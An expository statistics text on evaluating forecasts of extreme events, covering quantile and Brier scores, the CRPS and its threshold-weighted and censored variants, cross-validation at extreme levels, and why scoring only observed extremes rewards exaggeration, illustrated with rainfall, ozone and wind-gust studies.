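The choice of s can also change which forecast scores better. In the running example at level 0.99, the true quantile is 46.05, so a forecast of 35 is too low and a forecast of 60 is too high. On the ordinary scale their expected scores are 0.552 and 0.525, so 60 does better. If s instead measures damage that is zero up to 50 and proportional to the excess above 50, then the forecast of 35 does better.

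*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes a way to check whether a ranking depends on s. The method starts with the simplest s, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a value θ. The penalty is then α if the forecast was too low and θ lies between it and the outcome, 1 − α if the forecast was too high and θ lies between the two, and zero otherwise. Every other s is a weighted combination of such jumps, so a forecast whose average penalty is at least as low as another's at every θ does at least as well under every s. A Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, plots these averages against θ.

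The true 0.99 quantile and the rival's, 33.26, have the same expected penalty at every θ outside the range between them. At every θ inside that range, the true quantile has the lower expected penalty. At θ = 40, for example, its expected penalty is 0.0098 and the rival's is 0.0181. The true quantile therefore beats the rival's on any scale that rises somewhere in that range. The expected penalty curves for the forecasts of 35 and 60 cross at θ = 46.05, so a user has to decide which values of θ matter.

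### The running example

For an outcome that is exponential with mean 10, the expected score of a forecast q is

10e^(−q/10) + (1 − α)(q − 10).

The table compares the true quantiles with those of the normal rival.

| Level | True quantile | Rival's quantile | Expected score, truth | Expected score, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 23.03 | 22.82 | 2.3026 | 2.3028 |
| 0.95 | 29.96 | 26.45 | 1.498 | 1.533 |
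| 0.99 | 46.05 | 33.26 | 0.461 | 0.592 |
| 0.999 | 69.08 | 40.90 | 0.069 | 0.198 |

The rival's score is 2 percent worse at level 0.95 and 29 percent worse at 0.99. As with the Brier score at higher thresholds, a lower score at a higher level does not mean a better forecast, because the factor 1 − α shrinks as the level α rises.

At level 0.99, the true quantile's score of 0.461 consists of about 0.36 from outcomes below the forecast and 0.10 from outcomes above it. The rival forecast's score of 0.592 consists of about 0.24 and 0.36. The rival is penalized less for outcomes below it because it is closer to them, but more for the 3.6 percent of outcomes that exceed it. In a small test set with few such outcomes, the rival can easily get a better score than the true quantile.

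### Counting how often outcomes exceed the forecast

A simpler check is to count. If a forecast is the 0.99 quantile, about 1 percent of outcomes should exceed it. *Penalized estimation of GEV parameters for extreme quantile regression* (2026) recommends a standardized version of this count as particularly useful for extreme quantiles, and *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (2026) uses it to rank four methods. The measure is

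(number of outcomes below the forecast − nα)/√(nα(1 − α)),

where n is the number of test cases. Zero is ideal, and a large negative value means that the forecasts were too low.

The number of exceedances can show whether forecasts are biased high or low, which the quantile score does not. But it can't rank forecasts, because a forecast that uses no information about the day can still have the right number of exceedances. Suppose half of all days are calm, with exponentially distributed rainfall of mean 5 mm, and half are stormy, with mean 15 mm. One forecaster can tell the two apart and gives 0.99 quantiles of 23.0 mm on calm days and 69.1 mm on stormy days. Another gives 58.7 mm every day. Rainfall exceeds each forecaster's quantile on 1 percent of days overall, but the constant forecast is far too high on calm days, and rainfall exceeds it on 2 percent of stormy days. The informed forecaster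 has the better expected quantile score, 0.461 against 0.637.

Absurd forecasts can also be exceeded at the right rate. In the running example, a forecaster could report 0 on a randomly chosen 1 percent of days and 1,000 on the rest. Outcomes would exceed the forecast on almost exactly 1 percent of days, as they should, but the expected quantile score would be 9.9 instead of 0.461. Gneiting and Raftery's constant interval likewise covered the right share of outcomes but scored badly.

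If the test cases are independent, a correct quantile gives a standardized count whose average absolute value is at most 1. In *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression*, the best of the four methods averaged 39.0 at level 0.99 and 411 at level 0.9999, and the worst averaged 41.7 and 446. These values are too large to be explained by chance. All four methods failed the test badly, so their ranking is weak evidence that the best one predicts extremes well.

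*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) calls overall checks of this kind weak forms of reliability. It also splits the quantile score into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty, as Murphy did for the Brier score. The statistician recalibrates the forecasts as Siegert does, but uses the quantile of the outcomes that followed similar forecasts instead of the observed frequency. Merging neighbouring groups where necessary ensures that the corrected values never fall as the forecasts rise. In the example of calm and stormy days, neither forecaster has any calibration error in a large sample, so the informed forecaster's advantage of 0.176 is entirely resolution.

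The gust study compares two models that predict daily peak gusts at German stations withheld from the fitting. The first uses the same regression coefficients everywhere, and the second lets some of them vary across the country. The second model's quantile score was 2 to 5 percent better at the typical station, depending on the quantile level. At most levels the gain came from better resolution, and its calibration error was slightly larger than the first model's, so a comparison on calibration alone would have favoured the first model.

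### Levels with few exceedances

The gust study goes up to level 0.999. Its test data cover at most nine seasons of 184 days at each station, so even a perfect 0.999 quantile would have fewer than two expected exceedances per station. The score at such levels therefore depends on a few outcomes.

Opitz, Huser and colleagues (2018), in *INLA goes extreme*, had to choose between models in this situation for a 2017 challenge to predict the 0.998 quantile of daily rainfall for each month at Dutch stations, some of which had no data. The organizers released records for 1972–1995 and used the quantile score to evaluate predictions on data from 1996–2016. A complete 24-year record has 744 January days, of which one or two would typically exceed the 0.998 quantile.

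Their model has three parts, which describe the amount of rain on wet days, the chance of exceeding a high threshold, and the size of the excess, which follows a generalized Pareto distribution. It has three settings: the threshold, the distance over which stations share information, and how smoothly rainfall may change from week to week. They tried 500 combinations of these settings. For each, they left out one of 35 stations or one of 24 years at a time, refitted the model, and added up the quantile scores at level 0.998 on the data left out. This took 29,500 fits and about half a million core-hours.

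The scores clearly favoured lower thresholds, which leave more data for fitting the tail. They said little about the other two settings:

| Rank | Distance over which stations share information | Weekly variation allowed | Threshold (quantile of wet days) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 km | 0.010 | 0.92 | 1511.3 |
| 2 | 100 km | 0.020 | 0.90 | 1514.2 |
| 3 | 75 km | 0.020 | 0.93 | 1520.2 |
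| 4 | 25 km | 0.015 | 0.91 | 1526.6 |
| 5 | 250 km | 0.025 | 0.91 | 1526.8 |

The first and fifth combinations differ by only 1 percent in score, although one shares information over five times the distance of the other. Opitz and colleagues describe the scores as noisy and found it hard to generalize about these settings. They suggest that scoring at a level below the target might prevent overfitting, but a trial at 0.995 made no major difference. Their final predictions clearly beat simple benchmarks and were comparable to the best entry in the competition. The quantile score was therefore useful for avoiding poor models, but not for choosing a single best one.

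### Levels with no exceedances

When no outcome exceeds any of the forecasts, the lowest forecast always gets the best quantile score, regardless of its accuracy. The penalty for each outcome y is then (1 − α)(q − y), so the average penalty is (1 − α) times the distance from the forecast q to the average outcome. In the running example at level 0.999, a test set of 100 outcomes has an 18 percent chance of containing none above the rival's quantile of 40.9, in which case the rival always scores better than the true quantile of 69.1.

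The same problem affects fitting. If a sample of n values has no predictors and α is above 1 − 1/n, the sample maximum minimizes the total quantile score, however far above it the true quantile lies. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) warns that minimizing the score directly can produce a large bias at extreme levels. The usual remedy is to estimate a moderately high quantile directly and extend it with a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the values above it. This produces a prediction beyond the data, but the quantile score on those data still can't be used to judge its accuracy.

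In *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles*, Gandy, Jana and Veraart (2020) propose testing each method on an easier problem that is equally extreme relative to its data. Suppose there are 7,500 observations and the target is the level that one outcome in 15,000 exceeds. The steps are as follows.

1. Work out the expected number of exceedances of the target in the full sample. Here it is one half.
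2. Decide how many exceedances the validation data should contain on average, for example 8.
3. Find a smaller training sample and a lower level for which the expected number of exceedances in training is again one half. The answer is 441 observations and the level that an outcome exceeds once in about 882 times.
4. Divide the data into 17 parts of 441. Fit each candidate method to one part, predict the lower quantile, and compute its quantile score on the other 16 parts. Repeat for every part and average.
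5. Do the same with 1, 2 and 4 expected validation exceedances in place of 8, which gives 3, 5 and 9 parts. Average the four results, pick the method with the lowest score, and refit it to all 7,500 observations to predict the original target.

If the target level is p, the sample size is n and the validation data should contain an average of a exceedances, the lower level is p − a/n and the training size is n/(1 + a/(n(1 − p))). This split reverses that of ordinary cross-validation, which trains on most of the data and tests on a small part. Gandy and colleagues also tried a version that trains on all parts but one. That version has to use levels so close to the target that the whole sample is expected to contain fewer than one exceedance, so much of the original problem remains.

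They tested both versions on 1,000 simulated data sets from each of seven distributions. The candidates were 20 generalized Pareto fits with different thresholds, plus the sample maximum. They compared both versions with the ordinary approach, which fits every candidate to all the data and scores it on the same data. For six of the distributions, the table gives the root-mean-square error of the chosen prediction, of the median of the 21 predictions, and of a prediction picked at random.

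| True distribution | Ordinary score | Train on one part | Train on all but one | Median prediction | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = −0.5 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | 586 | 69 | 113 | 134 | 169 |
| Equal mix of ξ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.5 | 231 | 97 | 99 | 108 | 113 |
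| Gamma | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 99% uniform, 1% generalized Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | 25 | 412 | 62 | 17 | 322 |

The ordinary score did worse than a random pick for four of the six distributions. With ξ = 0.5, the true quantile is about 253, so the ordinary score's error of 586 makes the prediction useless. Training on one part reduced the error to 69. Some of this gain probably comes from scoring on data that the candidates had not seen, because training on all parts but one also improved on the ordinary score for ξ = 0.5.

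The remedy fails in the last row. Only 1 percent of the observations come from the heavy tail, so a part with 441 observations contains about four of them, compared with 75 in the ordinary approach, and most of the fits are poor. The remedy depends on the small parts having the same kind of tail as the full sample, which is hardest to verify when the extremes come from a rare process, such as hurricanes among ordinary storms. Taking the median of the candidates, which needs no scoring, did better than training on one part both here and for the gamma distribution.

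The size of the gains is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Gandy and colleagues reported that, at ξ = 0.5, the error was 125 for training on one part and 473 for the ordinary score. With tails this heavy, a few of the 1,000 simulated data sets can dominate the average. The ranking was the same in both versions, so it is more reliable than the size of the gains.

Gandy and colleagues' method also assumes that all observations come from one distribution. They leave predictors such as season or location to future work, so the method would have needed further development to solve the problem that Opitz and colleagues faced.

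Real data have no known true quantile to check against, and the three approaches can give very different predictions. Gandy and colleagues used them to predict the 150-year level from 3,303 wet winter days at a Californian station. The prediction was 1,847 with the ordinary score, 2,228 with training on one part, and 2,727 with training on all but one part. They give these figures in millimetres, but the archive that supplied the data records rainfall in tenths of a millimetre, so the predictions are almost certainly 185, 223 and 273 mm. These would lead an engineer to build drains of very different sizes, and the simulations support the middle figure only if 75 years of rain at that station resemble the distributions on which training on one part did well.

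## Reading the two scores together and combining them

The Brier score and the quantile score both measure the distance between the forecast curve F and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the observed value y. The outcome is on the horizontal axis and probability is on the vertical axis. A forecast that was certain of y would lie exactly on the step. The Brier score at threshold z is the squared vertical distance between the curve and the step at z. The quantile score at level α is the horizontal distance between them at height α, multiplied by 1 − α if the curve is to the right of the step and by α if it is to the left.

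If a model gives a station the same distribution every year, both scores test that distribution. In the running example, a threshold of 30 mm and a level of 0.95 test it at almost the same point. If the forecast changes from day to day, the two scores can test very different parts of the distribution. A threshold of 30 mm may lie far out in the tail of a calm day's forecast and in the middle of a stormy day's, whereas the 0.95 quantile is always in the upper tail.

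### One area, added up in two ways

The CRPS is both the Brier score added up over all thresholds and twice the quantile score added up over all levels:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = 2 ∫ QS(α) dα,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise, QS(α) is the quantile score at level α, and α runs from 0 to 1. To see why, take the area between the curve and the step, and give each point in it a weight that depends on its height α. The weight is 2(1 − α) to the right of y and 2α to the left.

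1. Cut the area into vertical strips. A strip to the right of y runs from height F(z) up to 1, and its weights add up to (1 − F(z))². A strip to the left runs from 0 up to F(z), and its weights add up to F(z)². These are the Brier scores at z.
2. Cut the same area into horizontal strips. The strip at height α has length |q − y|, where q is the forecast quantile, and every point in it has the same weight. The total is twice the quantile score at α.

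In the running example, the expected CRPS is 5.00 for the true distribution and 5.26 for the rival. For the true distribution, the Brier scores add up to 5.00 and the quantile scores to 2.50. A statistician with a formula for the forecast distribution can often calculate the CRPS directly instead of adding up these scores. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012) derived CRPS formulas for the generalized extreme value and generalized Pareto distributions in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*. For the exponential distribution with mean 10, the formula is y − 20F(y) + 5, so an outcome of 10 scores 2.4 and an outcome of 50 scores 35.1.

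### Ozone in the southeastern United States

The ozone study by Reich and colleagues shows how differently the two scores can rank the parts of a model. Each of their models turned an air-quality simulator's output for a given day and place into a distribution for the ozone that a monitor would record there. They held back 13,645 readings for testing, a random half of those from July to September 2005.

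They varied the models in three ways. The parameters of the distribution could be linear or quadratic functions of the simulator's output. The upper tail could be normal or generalized Pareto. The rest of the distribution could be normal or more flexible, but this choice made little difference. The table gives the results for the four models with a normal centre. Its quantile scores include a factor of 2, so they are twice what the formula used so far would give.

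| Score (smaller is better) | Straight line, normal tail | Straight line, Pareto tail | Quadratic, normal tail | Quadratic, Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile score, level 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| Quantile score, level 0.99 | 0.521 | 0.507 | 0.518 | 0.498 |
| Quantile score, level 0.995 | 0.302 | 0.287 | 0.299 | 0.284 |
| Brier score × 100, 80 ppb | 2.11 | 2.11 | 1.98 | 1.95 |
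| Brier score × 100, 90 ppb | 0.427 | 0.440 | 0.350 | 0.344 |
| Brier score × 100, 100 ppb | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.078 | 0.077 |

The Pareto tail improves the quantile score at level 0.995 by 5 percent, and the quadratic curve improves it by 1 percent. But the quadratic curve improves the Brier score at 90 parts per billion (ppb) by about 20 percent, while the Pareto tail makes that score 3 percent worse when added to the straight line and 2 percent better when added to the quadratic curve.

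Reich and colleagues explain that most readings above 80 ppb occur on days when the simulator's output is high. On those days 80 ppb is near the centre of the forecast distribution, so the Brier score mostly measures how well the model places the centre. The 0.99 quantile is in the tail of every day's distribution, so the quantile score at that level depends on the tail's shape.

Neither score alone would have been enough to choose a model. The Brier scores gave no reason to prefer the Pareto tail, although the choice of tail noticeably changes the predicted yearly maximums, and the quantile scores made the quadratic curve look like a minor refinement. Reich and colleagues used the model with the quadratic curve and the Pareto tail, which had the best or nearly the best results on both scores. A cubic curve slightly improved the scores at moderate levels but did poorly at extreme ones, which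 they attribute to overfitting.

The study reports no standard errors for these scores. Only about 136 of the 13,645 test readings would exceed a correct 0.99 quantile, and about 68 would exceed a correct 0.995 quantile, so the 1 percent differences are weak evidence. The Pareto tail's advantage is more believable because it appeared at both levels in all four pairs of models, though the pairs shared the same test data.

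The study also scored a plain linear regression on the simulator's output, fitted separately at each monitor. The regression predicts one number per day, and Reich and colleagues used that number as the forecast for every quantile. Its score at level 0.99 was 7.66, about 15 times that of the models in the table. The high score reflects the mistake that Shaby and Reich warned against in 2012, using a central prediction to forecast the tail.

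### Peak winds at Valkenburg

Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir compared models of the day's strongest gust at Valkenburg in the Netherlands on 3,104 days between January 2001 and July 2009. The models estimated the gust from other weather observed the same day, such as mean wind, rain and air pressure, rather than forecasting it in advance. They scored the models on each year after fitting them to the other years.

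Three of the models used a GEV distribution for the gust and differed only in how their parameters were estimated. The fourth used a lognormal distribution for the gust factor, the proportion by which the gust exceeds the mean wind, as is common in wind engineering. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir chose thresholds from the wind scale: near gale from 14 m/s, gale from 18 m/s and storm from 25 m/s. The table compares the GEV model fitted by maximum likelihood with the lognormal model. Skill is relative to a GEV distribution that stays the same every day.

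| Measure | GEV score | Lognormal score | GEV skill | Lognormal skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier × 100, 14 m/s | 6.19 | 6.55 | 69% | 67% |
| Brier × 100, 18 m/s | 3.27 | 3.70 | 64% | 59% |
| Brier × 100, 25 m/s | 0.41 | 0.66 | 53% | 24% |
| Quantile × 10, level 0.95 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 67% | 61% |
| Quantile × 10, level 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 64% | 56% |

The lognormal model's Brier score is a tenth as large at 25 m/s as at 14 m/s, yet its skill falls from 67 to 24 percent. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir warn against comparing scores across thresholds or levels. The scores are smaller at higher thresholds because exceedances are rarer. They attribute the smaller scores to fewer data, but every day enters the average at every threshold. The published scores and skills imply that the gust exceeded 25 m/s on about 0.9 percent of days (some 27 in all), 18 m/s on about 10 percent and 14 m/s on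 about 27 percent, which makes 14 m/s hardly a tail threshold.

Skill also tends to fall for rare events, but both models are compared with the same reference, so the much faster fall in the lognormal model's skill is informative. The gap at 25 m/s is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.09 for the Brier score. At level 0.99, which is about as rare, the gap in the quantile score is 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.10, and Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir do not count it as significant. So the Brier score separated the models more clearly in the far tail at Valkenburg, while the quantile score did so in the ozone study.

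The two studies agree on what each score responds to. In the Valkenburg data, all four models were well calibrated on days with strong mean wind, and gusts far above the forecast occurred only on days with weak or moderate wind. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir consider these errors unimportant because dangerous gusts are very unlikely on such days. The quantile score still penalizes them because every day has a 0.99 quantile. The Brier score at 25 m/s is barely affected by them because the forecast probability and the outcome are both almost always close to zero on a calm day.

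### Weighting the thresholds or the levels

A study that reports Brier scores at seven thresholds and quantile scores at four levels leaves the reader to combine eleven comparisons. The CRPS combines them all, but most of it comes from outside the upper tail. In the running example, the rival's expected CRPS is 0.263 higher than the true distribution's. Of that difference, 0.072 comes from thresholds below zero, where the rival puts probability on impossible values, and 0.007 comes from thresholds above 30.

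The ordinary CRPS can therefore prefer a forecast with a useless tail. Moving all of the true exponential distribution's probability above 30 down to 30 gives a forecast that rules out anything larger, and its expected CRPS is 5.012. An exponential forecast with mean 11, which slightly overstates every exceedance probability, scores worse at 5.024.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, proposed weighting the sum to put the emphasis where the user wants it. They were replacing an earlier test that weighted the likelihood, which a forecaster could improve by misreporting. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

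∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

and the quantile-weighted CRPS is

2 ∫ w(α) QS(α) dα.

Both are proper for any nonnegative weights that do not depend on the outcome. Loveday and Hertneky describe the threshold-weighted CRPS as the most widely used weighted score.

The simplest weight is 1 above a threshold t and 0 below it. With t = 30, the expected score of the true distribution in the running example is

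∫ e^(−z/10)(1 − e^(−z/10)) dz from 30 upwards = 10e^(−3) − 5e^(−6) = 0.485.

The rival's expected score is 0.493, which exceeds the true distribution's by 0.007, the integral of the squared difference between their exceedance probabilities. The forecast that rules out values above 30 scores 0.498 and the exponential forecast with mean 11 scores 0.487, so these two now rank in the correct order. With a weight of 1 on quantile levels above 0.95, the quantile-weighted CRPS is 0.087 for the true distribution and 0.096 for the rival.

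### Clipping

Ordinary CRPS software can compute the threshold-weighted CRPS if every value below the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, is first replaced by the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 30, an ensemble of 5, 12, 25 and 40 becomes 30, 30, 30 and 40, and an outcome of 50 stays at 50.

1. Clip the members to 30, 30, 30 and 40. The outcome stays at 50.
2. The average distance between a member and the outcome is (20 + 20 + 20 + 10)/4 = 17.5.
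3. The average distance between two members, counting each member paired with itself, is 3.75.
4. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, 17.5 − 1.875 = 15.625.

The integral gives the same answer. The forecast has F = 0.75 between 30 and 40 and F = 1 between 40 and 50, and the outcome lies above all these thresholds, so the penalty is 10 × 0.75² + 10 × 1² = 15.625. If the outcome had been 10, clipping would have raised it to 30, and the score would have been 0.625 because the member at 40 was a false alarm.

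Clipping works because it makes the forecast and outcome curves both zero at every threshold below 30, so they agree perfectly there, and leaves them unchanged above 30. The same idea extends to other weights. According to the *Weighted scoring rules* page of the scoringrules documentation, the statistician transforms the forecast and the outcome by a function whose slope is the weight, then computes the ordinary CRPS.

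*How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on short-range rain forecasts, shows why clipping helps even when the user cares about ordinary rain. Its radar data are in dBZ, a logarithmic scale, and record a point with no echo as −32.5. The values −32.5 and 0 both mean no rain, but they are as far apart as 10, the study's threshold for rain, and 42.5, which is heavy rain. Differences among the dry values dominated the ordinary CRPS. Clipping the 20 ensemble members and the observation at 10 dBZ removed these differences.

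*Beyond the record* (2026) clips AI weather forecasts at each place's historical record and at higher values. Because a clipped score does not measure errors below the threshold, the paper reports the ordinary CRPS alongside the clipped one.

### Choosing the weights

There is no general rule for choosing weights. The scoringrules documentation calls the choice "very application-specific" and lists the common options. The threshold is usually a high quantile of past observations or a figure from policy, such as a warning level. A smooth weight that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold suits a user whose losses do not begin at a sharp boundary. A weight of 1 everywhere plus an extra amount above the threshold keeps some emphasis on the rest of the distribution and makes the score strictly proper again.

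In the running example, with a weight of 1 above 30, the rival's score is 0.007 worse than the true distribution's, and thresholds above 50 account for only 3 percent of that difference. Someone who cares about exceedances of 50 should put the threshold at 50, though the comparison will then need much more data.

Changing the threshold does not always change the ranking. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models and one physics-based model on global forecasts for 2020. It used 101 thresholds at each place, from the lowest to the highest value recorded there between 1979 and 2019. The ranking stayed much the same across these thresholds, with the AI models GraphCast and FuXi generally ahead.

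These models predict single numbers, so Biegert and colleagues first converted each prediction into a distribution. They fitted the distributions to the test observations themselves, so the scores measure how much information the predictions contain, not how good a forecast a user would have had. When they fitted the distributions to 2018 and 2019 instead, no forecast allowed for a new record, because the method gives probability only to values that occurred in the data used for fitting. Above the old record, the clipped score is then the amount by which the observation broke it for every model, so the score can't compare the models' tails there.

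### The censored likelihood score

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed a different way to concentrate on the tail in 2011, the same year as Gneiting and Ranjan. Their censored likelihood score adapts the logarithmic score. With a threshold t and a forecast density f, the penalty is

−log f(y) if y is above t, and −log F(t) if it is not.

An outcome above the threshold t gets the full logarithmic score. For any other outcome, the score uses only the fact that it did not exceed t, and penalizes the forecast according to the probability it gave to that event. Statisticians use the term "censored" for such data, such as a reading known only to lie below an instrument's limit.

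In the running example with t = 30, the true distribution scores 0.05 and the rival 0.02 when the outcome is 10. The rival does slightly better because it gives exceedances a smaller probability. When the outcome is 50, the true distribution scores 7.3 and the rival 11.2. The expected scores are 0.362 for the true distribution and 0.431 for the rival.

The censored likelihood score and the threshold-weighted CRPS differ most on very large outcomes. For an outcome of 100, the censored likelihood score is 12.3 for the true distribution and 43.7 for the rival, a gap of 31, and the gap keeps growing with the outcome. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the rival's score is never more than 0.82 worse than the true distribution's. A single huge outcome therefore does much more to separate the two forecasts under the censored likelihood score, but a single faulty reading can also distort the comparison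 much more. Like the logarithmic score, the censored likelihood score also has difficulties with simulated draws and with forecasts that have an upper bound.

### Weighted scores that lose information

Another adaptation of the logarithmic score, the conditional likelihood score, evaluates only the shape of the tail. If the outcome y is above t, the penalty is minus the logarithm of f(y)/(1 − F(t)), the forecast density given that the outcome exceeds t. Otherwise the penalty is zero. The score is proper, but it doesn't depend on the forecast probability of an exceedance. In the running example, a forecast with the right distribution of outcomes beyond 30 would score the same as the true distribution on every data set, even if it put the chance of exceeding 30 at 0.5 instead of 0.05.

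de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argue that a score for a region should keep two things, the shape of the forecast inside the region and the total probability outside it. Censoring does this, and conditioning discards the probability. They illustrate the need for a focused score with a vase that holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He believes that there are one silver, four orange and one blue, and his friend Pam believes that there are two silver, one orange and three blue.

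The ordinary logarithmic score favours Pam in expectation because she is right about the blue balls, which make up half the vase. But Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, 1/6, while Pam thinks it is 1/3. The censored score treats all losing colours alike, and its expected value is 0.45 for Jim and 0.52 for Pam, where lower is better. The conditional score would not separate them, because both are certain that the ball is silver given that it is silver.

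Adding a separate score, such as the Brier score, for whether the outcome falls in the region can repair the conditional approach. According to the scoringrules documentation, the two parts may be on different scales, and the package does not offer the combination. Censoring avoids this problem because one score covers both parts. de Punder and colleagues extend censoring from the logarithmic score to other proper scores, and prove that the censored likelihood gives the most powerful test between two given forecasts.

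De Punder and colleagues' criticism applies to the threshold-weighted CRPS when the weight covers a middle range, such as the wind speeds at which a turbine runs. The score then depends on how the forecast divides the remaining probability between speeds that are too low and speeds that are too high, which is information from outside the range. De Punder and colleagues accept that this information can be useful in some applications. The criticism does not apply to a single upper tail, where the threshold-weighted CRPS already amounts to censoring.

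### Training models with weighted scores

Statisticians also use scores to fit models, by choosing the parameters that give the best average score on the training data. If the family of models contains the true distribution, fitting with any strictly proper score will recover it, given enough data. Real families rarely contain the true distribution, and then different scores lead to different approximations of it.

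In the wind study, the GEV model fitted by minimizing the CRPS scored slightly better than the one fitted by maximum likelihood at all three thresholds and at every quantile level, though the differences were mostly within sampling error. However, the CRPS was less sensitive to the shape parameter ξ, and the estimates of ξ had larger standard errors under it, which is a drawback if the model is used to predict far beyond the data.

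Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested the effect of favouring the tail in the training score by simulating a mixture of two imperfect forecasts of a normal outcome. One forecast was calibrated overall but not in the tail, while the other was exactly right above each day's mean and too spread out below it. Minimizing the logarithmic score over 100,000 cases put a weight of 0.72 on the forecast that was calibrated overall. As they added more of the censored likelihood score to the training score, this weight moved towards zero, and the mixture became the forecast with the correct tail. Its average logarithmic score was 1.58, worse than the original mixture's 1.52.

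They then trained models to forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, using data from April 2019 to December 2020, and tested them on the following 15 months. The extreme threshold was 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5 percent of the training observations exceeded. They could not train on the threshold-weighted CRPS alone, because many different forecasts below 12.5 m/s would have scored equally well. Instead they added five times that score to the ordinary CRPS, which gives thresholds above 12.5 m/s six times the weight of lower ones.

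Wessel and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for poor calibration, either overall or in the tail. Their measure of tail calibration error combines how often the wind exceeds 12.5 m/s and by how much. The table compares the results for their simplest model, a normal distribution cut off at zero, with those for the same model trained on the CRPS alone.

| Added to the CRPS in training | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Overall calibration error | Tail calibration error |
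|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.1% worse | 0.1% better | 14% worse | 45% better |
| Penalty for overall calibration error | 0.3% worse | 1.0% worse | 17% better | 10% worse |
| Penalty for tail calibration error | 4.8% worse | 1.2% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |

Training on the weighted score nearly halved the tail calibration error and barely worsened the CRPS, but it improved the weighted score itself by only 0.1 percent. Penalizing tail calibration error directly reduced that error further but made the forecasts worse on every other measure, including the weighted score. A forecast can have a well-calibrated tail and still be poor at telling dangerous days from safe ones. The 187 percent increase in overall calibration error looks alarming mainly because the original model's error was small.

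Wessel and colleagues found that neural networks trained on the CRPS also had poorly calibrated tails, so more flexible models did not remove the need for a choice. They had to find the amount of extra weight by experiment because it has no natural value. Their printed formula for the censored likelihood score has a wrong sign, so training with it would reward a model on ordinary days for giving extremes a high probability.

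### Threshold weights or quantile weights

Gneiting and Ranjan offered both quantile and threshold weights, and Shaby and Reich recommended using the quantile score and the Brier score side by side. Biegert and colleagues (2026) consider the quantile-weighted CRPS "generally less useful" than the threshold-weighted CRPS because quantile weights emphasize part of the forecast distribution instead of particular outcomes. For example, the 0.99 quantile of a calm day's forecast is extreme for that day but may be an ordinary amount of wind or rain.

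In the earlier example of calm and stormy days, suppose a model is right about stormy days but puts the 0.99 quantile on calm days at 13 mm when it should be 23 mm. Its expected quantile score on calm days almost doubles, from 0.23 to 0.45. But rainfall exceeds 58.7 mm, the 0.99 quantile over all days, on only about 8 calm days in a million, so understating that chance would raise the model's expected Brier score on calm days by less than 10⁻⁹. The Brier score at this threshold barely reflects the error, which is appropriate for issuing flood warnings.

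The ozone study, by contrast, supports using the quantile score. Its Brier scores at high thresholds mostly tested the centre of the forecast on high-ozone days, and only the quantile scores showed clearly that the model needed a heavier tail than the normal. Quantile scores at high levels are more informative than Brier scores at a high threshold for a statistician who wants to check whether a tail model is right or use it to extrapolate to conditions that have not yet occurred.

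The objection to quantile weights is also weaker for the data Shaby and Reich had in mind. The 0.99 quantile of a station's yearly maximum is always an extreme value, so no calm cases dilute the average. But stations differ, and quantile weights would count a 100-year rainfall at a dry station even if it did no damage, while threshold weights at the level where damage begins would leave it out.

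## Why scoring only the observed extremes rewards exaggeration

A restricted score averages an ordinary score over only the cases in which something extreme happened. Newspapers do much the same when they judge a weather service only by the storms that struck. Restricted scores are a poor substitute for weighted scores because a forecaster can improve one by exaggerating, since the resulting false alarms fall in the excluded cases.

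If the statistician keeps only the years in which rainfall exceeded 100 mm, every Brier penalty is (1 − p)², and the forecast with the best score is p = 1 for every year and every station.

### A simulation with a known answer

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch and colleagues named the problem of choosing between an honest forecast and one that will look good after a disaster, and showed the effect in a simulation where the correct forecast is known. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise, both normal with mean zero. Their variances were 1/3 and 2/3, so the outcomes had a variance of 1.

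Three forecasters gave a distribution for each of 10,000 outcomes. The ideal forecaster knew the predictable part and the variance of the noise. A second forecaster knew only the long-run distribution and gave it for every outcome. The "extremist" knew what the ideal forecaster knew but added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average scores, where smaller is better. The top 5 percent are the outcomes above 1.64.

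| Score | Cases | Ideal | Long-run | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | All | 0.67 | 0.99 | 6.96 |
| Mean squared error | Top 5% | 2.12 | 4.30 | 1.61 |
| CRPS | All | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| CRPS | Top 5% | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Logarithmic score | All | 1.22 | 1.42 | 5.90 |
| Logarithmic score | Top 5% | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.88 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS above 1.64 | All | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.575 |
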